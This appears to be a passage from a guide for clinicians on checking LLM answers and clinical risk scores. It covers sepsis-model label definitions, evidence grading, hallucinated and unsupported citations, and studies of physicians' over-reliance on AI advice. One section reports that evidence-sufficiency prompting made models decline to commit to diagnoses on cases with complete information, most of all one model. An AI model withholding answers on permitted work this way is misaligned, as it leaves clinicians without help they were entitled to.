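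In three scenarios, a fourth tier showed whether the model could reproduce the trial's result in a matched group of patients. Physicians' confidence fell when it couldn't, though 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe this procedure afterward. The causal check covers how much weight a model's prediction deserves against a randomized trial.

The sample and the study design limit how far these results apply. Only 11% of the invited physicians took part, none was over 40, and 29 of the 32 were still in training. They had to pick red or blue and couldn't order a test or call a specialist. The screen labeled the trial "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant to the patient. The researchers also told the physicians whether the data covered the patient, but clinicians usually have to find that out themselves.

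The physicians always saw the warning after they had seen the prediction and acted on it. Hussain and colleagues suggest that software could require users to review a model's quality before seeing its prediction. Clinicians can do something similar by looking up a tool's training population before they first use it. The experiment didn't test this order, so nobody knows how much it would help.

### Whether LLMs notice missing facts

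An LLM could do part of this work by requesting missing facts, but the models in one recent test rarely did so unprompted. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 300 medical questions and cases, many of which lacked clinical details or test results that the originals had included.

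Each model answered every item twice, once with instructions only to give an accurate and safe answer, and once with evidence-sufficiency prompting. This second method instructs the model to list the evidence it has and the evidence it lacks, judge whether it has enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it doesn't.

The share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% with the simple instructions to 63.8% with evidence-sufficiency prompting, and potentially harmful treatment recommendations fell from 13.2% to 3.3%. But the share that identified the removed evidence rose only from 8.3% to 19.4%. Some items had nothing removed, which may have lowered these two percentages. Even so, an LLM that asks for more information may not have identified which missing information matters.

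The size of the safety gain depends on which model scores the answers. Afrasyab used a small OpenAI model to judge whether each answer was unsafely overconfident, meaning it gave a firm recommendation on too little evidence. By that measure, the rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of about 25 points. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers, the drop was 13.1 points. Two doctors then reviewed a sample of the answers that the OpenAI model had rated unsafe and Sonnet had rated safe. They agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge, so the smaller figure is more believable.

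The prompting also made the models less useful when nothing was missing. On cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, because the models often declined to commit to a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 lost only 2 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7 and Grok 4.3 lost 10, but Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 58. Those four losses average about 19 points, so more than an equal share of the cases behind the overall 30-point drop must have come from Gemini. An AI judge scored the diagnoses too, and no doctors checked its scores. Afrasyab also founded the company that paid for the study, a healthcare consultancy with no ties to the companies that make the models.

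The models differed so much that a clinician can't assume the same instruction will be safe in another tool. A gentler approach is to ask the neutral question first and then ask, "Which missing facts would change this advice, and how?" The LLM still gives its best answer, and the clinician gets a list to compare with the chart. Some indirect evidence supports this approach. In a subset of the items, Afrasyab used the same headings without telling the models to hold back, which produced 9.0 points of the 23.8-point drop in overconfidence. The study did not report whether that version also reduced correct diagnoses.

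### When to stop

Nobody can check every assumption. The advice to end the 12-year-old's visits also depends on the assumptions that the clinic opened the right child's chart, that the surgeon recorded the operation correctly, and that whoever last looked in the ear had a clear view. There are many more, and a doctor who tried to check them all would soon give up on checking altogether.

Clinicians can limit their checks to assumptions that, if false, would change what they do. Doctors already think this way about tests, since a blood test that can't alter the treatment usually isn't worth ordering. For each assumption, the clinician imagines that it is false and considers what they would do differently. If they would do nothing differently, they can move on. The rest are worth checking, starting with those that are quick to check or likely to be wrong.

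The time span is worth looking up, because the child needs more appointments if cholesteatoma can return after five years. Someone should also ask where the family lives, because the clinic might arrange some of those appointments closer to home if the family is four hours away. If the child was seven years and ten months old at the operation and the LLM took the age as eight, the recommendation doesn't change.

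Changing the action can also mean getting help. In scenario K, a doctor who learned that neither the trial nor the model covered the patient would have good reason to call a myeloma specialist, or to talk through the uncertainty with the patient, before choosing red or blue, even though this wouldn't show which to choose.

No study has tested this rule, and it depends on clinicians knowing enough about the subject to see which failures would matter. A surgeon who asks about an unfamiliar drug may not realize that the dose depends on kidney function, and so would not think to check it. The LLM's list of missing facts may help, but the models in Afrasyab's study seldom identified what was missing, so a pharmacist is a safer source.

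## Checking the definitions: what the words and labels measure

Even an output that fits the patient can mislead if its key words don't mean what the clinician thinks they mean. Suppose a clinician reads in an LLM's output that 60% of patients with sudden hearing loss recover after a certain treatment. The figure may match the source, but if the researchers counted people as recovered while they still had some hearing loss, the clinician would promise too much by telling a patient to expect normal hearing.

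Five items make a clinical claim specific enough to test:

- Outcome: what did the researchers measure?
- Threshold: how much of it counts as a success, a harm or a case?
- Comparator: better or worse than what?
- Time point: when did they measure it?
- Size of effect: how big was the difference?

*Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* says AI systems should state all of these except the threshold. Clinicians need the threshold too, because changing it can reclassify the same patient from a failure to a success. The table applies the five items to four common words, using invented figures.

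| Word | What an LLM might write | A version that a clinician can test |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | The drug improves heart failure | At six months, 45% of patients on the drug could walk at least 30 meters further in six minutes, compared with 30% on placebo |
| Safe | The drug is safe in older people | Over a year, 3% of patients over 75 had a bleed that needed a transfusion, compared with 2% on the usual drug |
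| High risk | This patient is at high risk of sepsis | At this hospital, 20% of patients who score above 30 develop sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria during their stay, compared with 3% of all patients |
| Significant | The treatment significantly reduces pain | At six weeks, pain had fallen 0.4 points more than with placebo on a 10-point scale, on which patients notice a change of about 2 |

Researchers call a difference "significant" when one at least that large would rarely arise by chance if the treatment did nothing. A trial with thousands of patients can therefore find a significant difference that is too small for any patient to notice. The clinician needs the size of the effect in absolute terms, since a treatment that halves a risk might cut it from 40% to 20% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

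"Safe" may mean only that nobody in a study came to serious harm, and a small study can easily miss a rare harm. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate. If none of *n* patients had a complication, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is about 5% after 60 patients without a serious bleed and about 0.1% after 3,000.

### Four definitions of recovered hearing

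Audiologists measure hearing with the pure-tone average, which is the quietest level in decibels (dB) at which a person can hear a tone, averaged over several pitches, so a lower number means better hearing. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* lists four meanings of "recovery", and an invented patient shows how much the choice between them matters.

A woman wakes up with sudden hearing loss in her left ear. Its pure-tone average is 65 dB, and she recognizes 44% of the words in a speech test. Three months after treatment, the average is 28 dB and she recognizes 88% of the words. Her right ear's average has stayed at 12 dB.

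| Definition of recovery | Her result | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hearing: 25 dB or lower | 28 dB | No |
| "Serviceable" hearing: 30 dB or lower | 28 dB | Yes |
| As good as the other ear (here, within 10 dB) | 16 dB worse | No |
| Better word recognition | Up from 44% to 88% | Yes |

An LLM's summary of several studies can hide differences in how they define recovery. If it reports that 40% of patients recover with one treatment and 55% with another, the treatments could still be equally good, because the first study may have required 25 dB and the second only 30 dB. The term "serviceable" has no fixed meaning either. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* uses a limit of 30 dB, while the Gardner-Robertson scale, which surgeons use for tumors of the hearing nerve, allows up to 50 dB if the patient recognizes at least half the words.

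A cut-off also doesn't show how much each patient improved. Someone who goes from 32 dB to 29 dB counts as recovered under the 30 dB definition, though they may not notice any difference. Someone who goes from 90 dB to 45 dB doesn't count as recovered, even though they could now be able to follow a conversation again. A doctor should therefore ask for the average change as well as the recovery rate. Which result matters most depends on the patient's goals, which are part of the assumption check.

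### What the first Epic Sepsis Model predicted

Risk scores depend on definitions that the clinician never sees. To train a model, developers label each past patient as having had the condition or not, and the model learns to predict that label. If the developers' definition of the condition differs from the clinician's, the score estimates the risk of something other than what the clinician has in mind.

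Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, is the best-documented example. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, said Epic's developers had based its label on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. This is the testers' account, not Epic's, but the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute also describes the developer's definition as based on treatment and care. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognize sepsis, and it can't learn much from the cases they miss, where a warning would help most.

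*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. It defined sepsis by criteria based on those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, which look for evidence such as organ dysfunction. It measured the model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Singh said the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, and did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

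The same study shows how often an alert was right. About 7% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, the model caught 33% of those, and it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations. Those three figures give the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ share with an alert = (0.33 × 0.07) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.13

In 1,000 hospitalizations, 70 patients have sepsis. The model flags 180 patients, 23 of whom have sepsis. The unrounded counts are 843 correct alerts out of 6,971, or 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. A doctor's conclusion about a flagged patient should also depend on the examination and other findings (see the section on deciding what to do).

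Some correct alerts were also of no use, because the clinician already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show poor circulation) as a sign that the clinician had recognized sepsis. They scored version 1 in three ways.

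| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital could correctly report either 0.87 or 0.47 for the same model. Only the last row covers warnings that would give the doctor new information, and there the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score that then seemed to confirm it.

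The label doesn't explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction is harder for any model because the chart contains less information. Orders are also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognized sepsis, since a doctor may request a lactate test without seriously suspecting it. Still, a doctor who gets an alert from version 1 after sending blood cultures shouldn't treat it as a second opinion.

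### What has changed in version 2

A clinician has to know which Epic sepsis model produced a score before looking up how good that model is. Epic released version 2 in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study. The version 1 results above therefore still applied to many clinicians. News reports still give the old version's poor results under the same name. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers a review of 22 studies that gave "the Epic Sepsis Model" an average AUROC of 0.65, and Epic replied that the studies were largely of its first-generation models. Epic also has a separate model for children, which detected only 36% of 189 sepsis cases in emergency departments, according to TechTarget's *Epic's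 pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*.

Epic trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues repeated the test that version 1 had failed, counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, it raised a flag a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

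Dutta and colleagues got a less consistent result at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, but it didn't fall when they used orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cutoff. Version 2 is clearly better than version 1 at warning doctors early, but how much better may depend on the hospital and on which order is used to mark when doctors recognized sepsis.

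The new label still depends partly on what doctors do. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records usually identify suspected infection by looking for cultures and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated therefore counts as not having it, and a correct warning about that patient counts as a false alarm.

Dutta and colleagues also compared three definitions of sepsis, using the same model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The PPVs in the table are for cut-offs that balance missed cases against false alarms.

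| Definition | Main use | What counts as sepsis | Share of encounters | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Suspected infection with organ dysfunction | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | At least two signs of widespread inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

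The paper's abstract describes performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of the PPV but not of the AUROC. The PPV for SEP-1 is lower partly because fewer patients meet that definition. A doctor and a quality manager could therefore both be right even if they disagree about whether the same alert was correct.

Even "Sepsis-3" doesn't always mean the same thing. Wong and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with the full SOFA score, which uses laboratory results and other signs from six organ systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used a short version based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

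Tuttle and colleagues' main finding is that the model's measured performance depends on the time point used. They studied version 2, without any local training, in 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, and used a cut-off of 25. Judged by the highest score in each hospitalization, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The first PPV is more useful for deciding whom to watch closely during a hospital stay, and the second for judging whether a patient is about to become septic this shift.

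Claims about early warning depend on how the onset of sepsis is defined. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A flag that comes three hours before "onset" could therefore be four hours late by their standard. But recognizing sepsis in a written case is easier than noticing it on a busy ward, and version 2 flagged many patients before their own doctors placed an order.

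Hospitals will have to ask the same question about newer tools, such as the Johns Hopkins University system described in HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). Its developers say it detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it, so a buyer should ask how the developers determined when clinicians first suspected sepsis.

### When cost stands in for need

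A proxy label is something easy to measure that developers use in place of what they want to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care program. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs, and the health systems treated a high score as a sign of high need. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. A doctor can catch this kind of problem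 by asking what recorded event the score predicts, and which patients could have the condition without that event.

### How to find the definition

The clinician can ask an LLM, "For each claim, give the outcome, threshold, comparator, time point and size of effect as the source states them, and write 'not stated' if any is missing." An answer of "not stated" shows which part of the claim is undefined. It's better not to suggest a definition, because the LLM may adopt it. The LLM may also supply a plausible definition that the researchers never used, so for an important decision the clinician should find the definition in the study's methods section.

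With a risk score or an image finding, the definition should be in the model's documentation. The clinician, or more realistically the hospital's informatics team, should look for:

- the version in use
- the event that the developers used as the label, and how they dated it
- the period that the prediction covers
- the local cut-off, and the PPV at that cut-off
- for an image system, whether a biopsy or an expert's opinion decided which training images showed disease

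Regulators require developers of certain tools to disclose some of this, as a later section explains. The team can put the answers on one page and attach it to the alert, so that nobody has to look for them at night.

Sometimes neither the LLM nor the documentation gives a definition. The clinician can then list the plausible meanings and consider what to do under each. If an undefined score marks a patient as "high risk" for sepsis, it could mean that sepsis is likely within hours, that it is likely at some point during the stay, or that doctors tend to treat similar patients for sepsis. Examining the patient and repeating the vital signs makes sense under all three meanings, so the doctor can do both without knowing which is correct. Starting strong antibiotics makes sense only under some of them, so for that decision the doctor should set the score aside and rely on the examination, the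 test results and the hospital's sepsis protocol.

The same approach works for written advice. If an LLM calls a treatment "safe" and can't identify which harms the researchers looked for, the clinician should check the drug's prescribing information or ask a pharmacist. The clinician should also leave the undefined word out of the chart and the conversation with the patient, because the next reader will be even less able to find out what it meant.

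## Checking the evidence: whether sources exist, say what is claimed, and apply

Once a clinician knows what a claim means, they need to find out what supports it. Doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, described checking LLM answers by gut feeling, rereading, challenging the model with more questions, and looking at the references. References reassured them, but *When fluency outpaces provenance* warns that a displayed citation often shows only that a source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that. The clinician has to check separately whether the source supports the claim and whether it applies to the patient.

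### Splitting the answer into claims

One paragraph from an LLM can mix sound facts with an unsupported one, so the clinician first splits the paragraph into claims that could each be true or false. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, compared three pharmacists who did this by hand with LLMs that did it automatically. In their scenario, a 23-year-old woman taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, thinks she might be pregnant and asks GPT-4o what to do.

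The pharmacists treated "blood tests, urine tests, and possibly an ultrasound" as three claims, and counted 16 claims in the whole answer. They searched Google and PubMed for evidence on each, and looked for contradictions, safety risks and omissions. They rated 13 claims true and three mostly true.

The answer could still have misled her. Near the start, it advised stopping isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, but at the end it advised stopping immediately, which the pharmacists considered correct. When Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the answer, the model rated every claim it found as true and missed the contradiction. Newer models may be better at this.

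GPT-4o took 42 seconds and the pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes. Few clinicians can spend 18 minutes on one answer, but that is only a little over a minute per claim, and most claims don't need checking. As with assumptions, clinicians need to check only the claims that would change the action if they were false. If the LLM were wrong about the ultrasound, a doctor seeing this patient would do little differently today. But whether the patient should stop the drug before the test result comes back affects what the doctor tells her now, so that claim is worth looking up even if the LLM gave no citation for it.

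### Whether the source exists

A clinician can search PubMed for a study's title, or look for a guideline on its publisher's website, in under a minute. How often this search finds nothing depends largely on whether the LLM searched for sources itself. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* quotes hallucination rates of 38% to 71%, but these figures are older and don't describe current tools that search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* gives a similar caution about its own results, because the researchers tested the models without retrieval.

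LLMs invent far fewer references when they can search. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 with web search and three specialized research tools on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. None of the tools invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When asked for 11 to 22 studies, ChatGPT-5 invented some on newer topics, including 17% of the references in one analysis. A clinician is therefore safer asking for the two or three most important sources than for a long bibliography.

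A reference to a real article can also contain a mistake. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, only 49.34% of the citations matched the PubMed record in every detail, but a small typing error counted the same as a false title. If a clinician can't find an article by its identification number, it's worth searching for its title before concluding that the article doesn't exist.

The reverse problem, a working link to the wrong article, is easier to miss. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions without searching. When they told the models to cite PubMed identification numbers, every number belonged to a real article. But 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's had no support in the cited article's title or abstract. For a claim about skin moisturizers, GPT-5 cited an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

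Finding a reference in another paper's bibliography doesn't prove that the source exists. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references. That is only about one in 24,000, but the rate rose 12-fold from 2023 through 2025.

### Whether the source states the claim

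Current tools are much better at finding real sources than at finding ones that support their claims. SourceCheckup, an automated test that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, checks whether the web sources LLMs cite support their medical answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least half of the responses in that test were not fully supported by their sources. A response falls into this group if even one of its statements is unsupported, so the share of unsupported statements is lower.

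Zhang and colleagues then gave 14 newer LLMs an easier task. They wrote 222 questions answerable from four heart and diabetes guidelines, gave each model sections of those guidelines, and told it to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported 75.6% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. An LLM judged whether the quotes supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims.

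The researchers sorted the shortfalls into four types. In the table, the aspirin example comes from an answer by Claude Opus 5, and the others are invented.

| Type of shortfall | What the quote states | What the LLM claims |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | Advise her about low-dose aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) | Advise her about low-dose aspirin, starting at 12 weeks |
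| Stronger recommendation | Doctors may consider the drug | Doctors should give the drug |
| Wider population | The drug helps people with diabetes | The drug helps adults |
| Association turned into a cause | People on the drug have fewer strokes | The drug prevents strokes |

Added details accounted for 347 of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. Many of these details had support elsewhere in the guideline. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections the model had read, the share of its claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A clinician who finds a quote too short should therefore open the section before rejecting the claim. This is worth doing when the missing detail is a dose or a start date, because the clinician may act on it.

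It also helps to ask the LLM for quotes that support every part of each claim. This instruction improved most models' performance but didn't close the gap. Performance may be worse in practice, since Zhang and colleagues made sure the answers were in the guidelines.

Some claims go slightly beyond their source. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives the example of a source that advises against a drug if a patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. An LLM cites it to claim that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. Two physicians accepted 82% of inferences like this, while GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, accepted 68%. The claim may well be right, but the same reasoning would also support the full dose for a patient with an eGFR of 35, who might need less. The drug's dosing table would show whether either patient needs an adjustment.

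### How strong the evidence is, and whom it covers

A source can state a claim clearly but have little evidence for it. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* advises clinicians to find out whether a claim rests on someone's experience, on expert recommendation, or on data that others could reproduce. A guideline may contain all three, so the clinician needs to read the rating next to a recommendation as well as the recommendation.

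Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates the whole body of evidence for each outcome:

- **High:** the true effect is very probably close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

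Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. The panel lowers the rating if the studies had serious flaws, contradicted each other, covered different patients or outcomes from those in the recommendation, or gave imprecise results, or if less favorable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating for observational studies, for example when the effect is very large.

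The panel separately rates each recommendation as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence if the alternative is likely to be fatal, so clinicians can't tell from the phrase "guidelines strongly recommend" how good the evidence is. Letter grades also mean different things in different organizations. OpenEvidence grades individual papers from A to D, while the American Diabetes Association's standards use E for expert opinion.

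An LLM can also make an open question look settled. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* gives the example of whether to put ventilation tubes in a child's ears during cleft palate repair. Specialists have no consensus on this, so if an LLM simply recommends the tubes, the clinician should ask which studies support them, which don't, and how each was designed.

To see whether the evidence applies to the patient, the clinician compares the study's entry criteria, or the conditions attached to the guideline's recommendation, with the chart. The clinician also checks the source's date, since a newer guideline may have replaced the one the LLM cites.

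The hardest problem to notice is a relevant study that the LLM left out. Di Febo and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for the same number of clinical studies as experts had included in systematic reviews of the four topics. The two sets overlapped by only 42%. Many of ChatGPT-5's other choices may have been good, but a clinician who reads only its list could miss an important trial. For a decision that needs a full check, the clinician should also look for evidence against the recommendation in PubMed or a current guideline.

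### A three-step version for busy clinics

Clinicians often don't have time to read the original studies. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* offers a short version for those occasions:

1. Confirm that the cited study or guideline exists in a credible database or official source.
2. Compare the claim with the conclusion of the abstract or the guideline's formal recommendation, so that a background remark doesn't pass for a main finding.
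3. Have the AI state the most important limits of the evidence, such as the patients whom the study excluded.

No one has measured how many errors these steps catch or how long they take. They should expose invented references and many claims that the cited source doesn't make, which is enough for a lot of targeted checks.

These steps miss several other problems. An abstract can leave out an awkward result, as Dutta and colleagues' abstract on the sepsis model did. The third step relies on the same LLM that may have exaggerated the claim, so it's better to read the entry criteria directly. None of the steps involves rating the strength of the evidence or looking for studies with conflicting results. They also treat each claim separately, so a clinician following them could miss the contradictory advice about isotretinoin.

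### How citations affect doctors' decisions

Reading the cited passages may help a doctor tell good advice from bad only part of the time, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system that answered dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook, and tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries.

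Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own choice.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 did better and one did worse. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, and none that saw CORA's answers without citations, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the citations.

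An average can improve even if doctors become worse at rejecting bad advice, so the researchers also calculated two rates:

- **Adoption rate for correct advice:** of the cases where the physician was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer. It was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- **Resistance rate to wrong advice:** of the cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the physician kept the right answer. It was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

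Ideally, both rates would be 100%. Someone who always followed the AI would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. These physicians were more discerning, but the rates changed sharply depending on how they had judged the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate for correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
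| Resistance rate to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians almost always kept their own correct answer if the citations looked unconvincing, but abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases if the citations looked convincing.

They had reason to give the citations some weight. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When at least two saw support for CORA's answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other questions. Apparent support is therefore a useful sign that an answer is correct, but it does little to protect the doctor when the answer is wrong.

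The resistance rates come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% rate is wide (17.2% to 52.6%), although it doesn't overlap with the interval for the 92.0% rate. Chanda and colleagues also didn't randomize the support. The physicians judged it after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. In that case, their ratings would partly be a result of changing their minds rather than the reason they did.

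The setting was artificial in other ways. The questions came mostly from medical exams, the physicians couldn't see which book or guideline a passage came from, and software had highlighted the sentences relevant to the topic. A doctor who recognizes that a passage comes from an outdated textbook might be less swayed by it.

Clinicians are likely to be misled by a passage that covers the right disease but doesn't settle the question. In one item in the study, physicians had to tell apart two forms of rosacea, a facial skin condition. One form causes lasting redness and visible blood vessels, and the other causes redness with pimples. A passage that describes only redness fits both, so it gives a doctor no reason to switch from one diagnosis to the other.

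Before giving up their own answer for the AI's, a doctor can look in the cited source for a sentence showing that the AI's answer is right and theirs is wrong. If there isn't one, the citation shouldn't change their mind. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing software that requires an explicit check before a doctor revises an answer, but nobody knows yet whether looking for such a sentence would raise the resistance rate.

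### Why more trust isn't better judgment

Some newer tools make sources much easier to check. UroBot, a chatbot for urologists, shows the source text alongside its references. In a randomized study, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared it with ChatGPT on ten cancer cases. UroBot scored 73% for correct recommendations and 84% for verifiable sources, against 50% and 35% for ChatGPT. In ChatGPT's answers, 28% of citations were nonexistent or outdated. The urologists also trusted UroBot more, which its better answers and sources partly justified. But about a quarter of UroBot's recommendations were still not correct, and greater trust does not help clinicians catch those.

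Physicians' preferences can also be a poor guide to the quality of citations. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence, which supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, did best on all five measures. Its largest lead was in source quality, where its wins exceeded its losses by 38.8 percentage points. But in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without their citations. The result was similar for physicians who did see the citations, but nobody checked whether the sources supported the claims.

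Atomic fact-checking automates the claim-by-claim check. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits an LLM's answer into single facts, compares each with medical guidelines, corrects errors, and links every fact to the passage that supports it. In the paper's evaluation, the system detected 50% of hallucinations.

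Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested the approach on cancer treatment recommendations in a randomized trial with 356 clinicians. The share who trusted the recommendations rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. This large increase could be good if clinicians had been rejecting sound advice.

Whether the rise in trust helps patients depends on which recommendations clinicians came to trust. Suppose an LLM makes 85 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and clinicians trust both kinds at the same rate. At 26.9%, they would trust about 23 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones, and at 66.5%, about 57 right and 10 wrong. They would use far more good advice but also accept more than twice as many errors, and would be no better at telling the two apart. The same overall rise would be much better for patients if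 the fact-checking lowered trust in the wrong recommendations.

Research on other kinds of explanation gives reason for caution. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies that found explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted LLM answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

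A hospital considering one of these tools should therefore ask for its adoption and resistance rates from tests that include wrong recommendations. Trust could rise when both rates improve, or when the adoption rate rises and the resistance rate falls.

### A real guideline with a wrong citation

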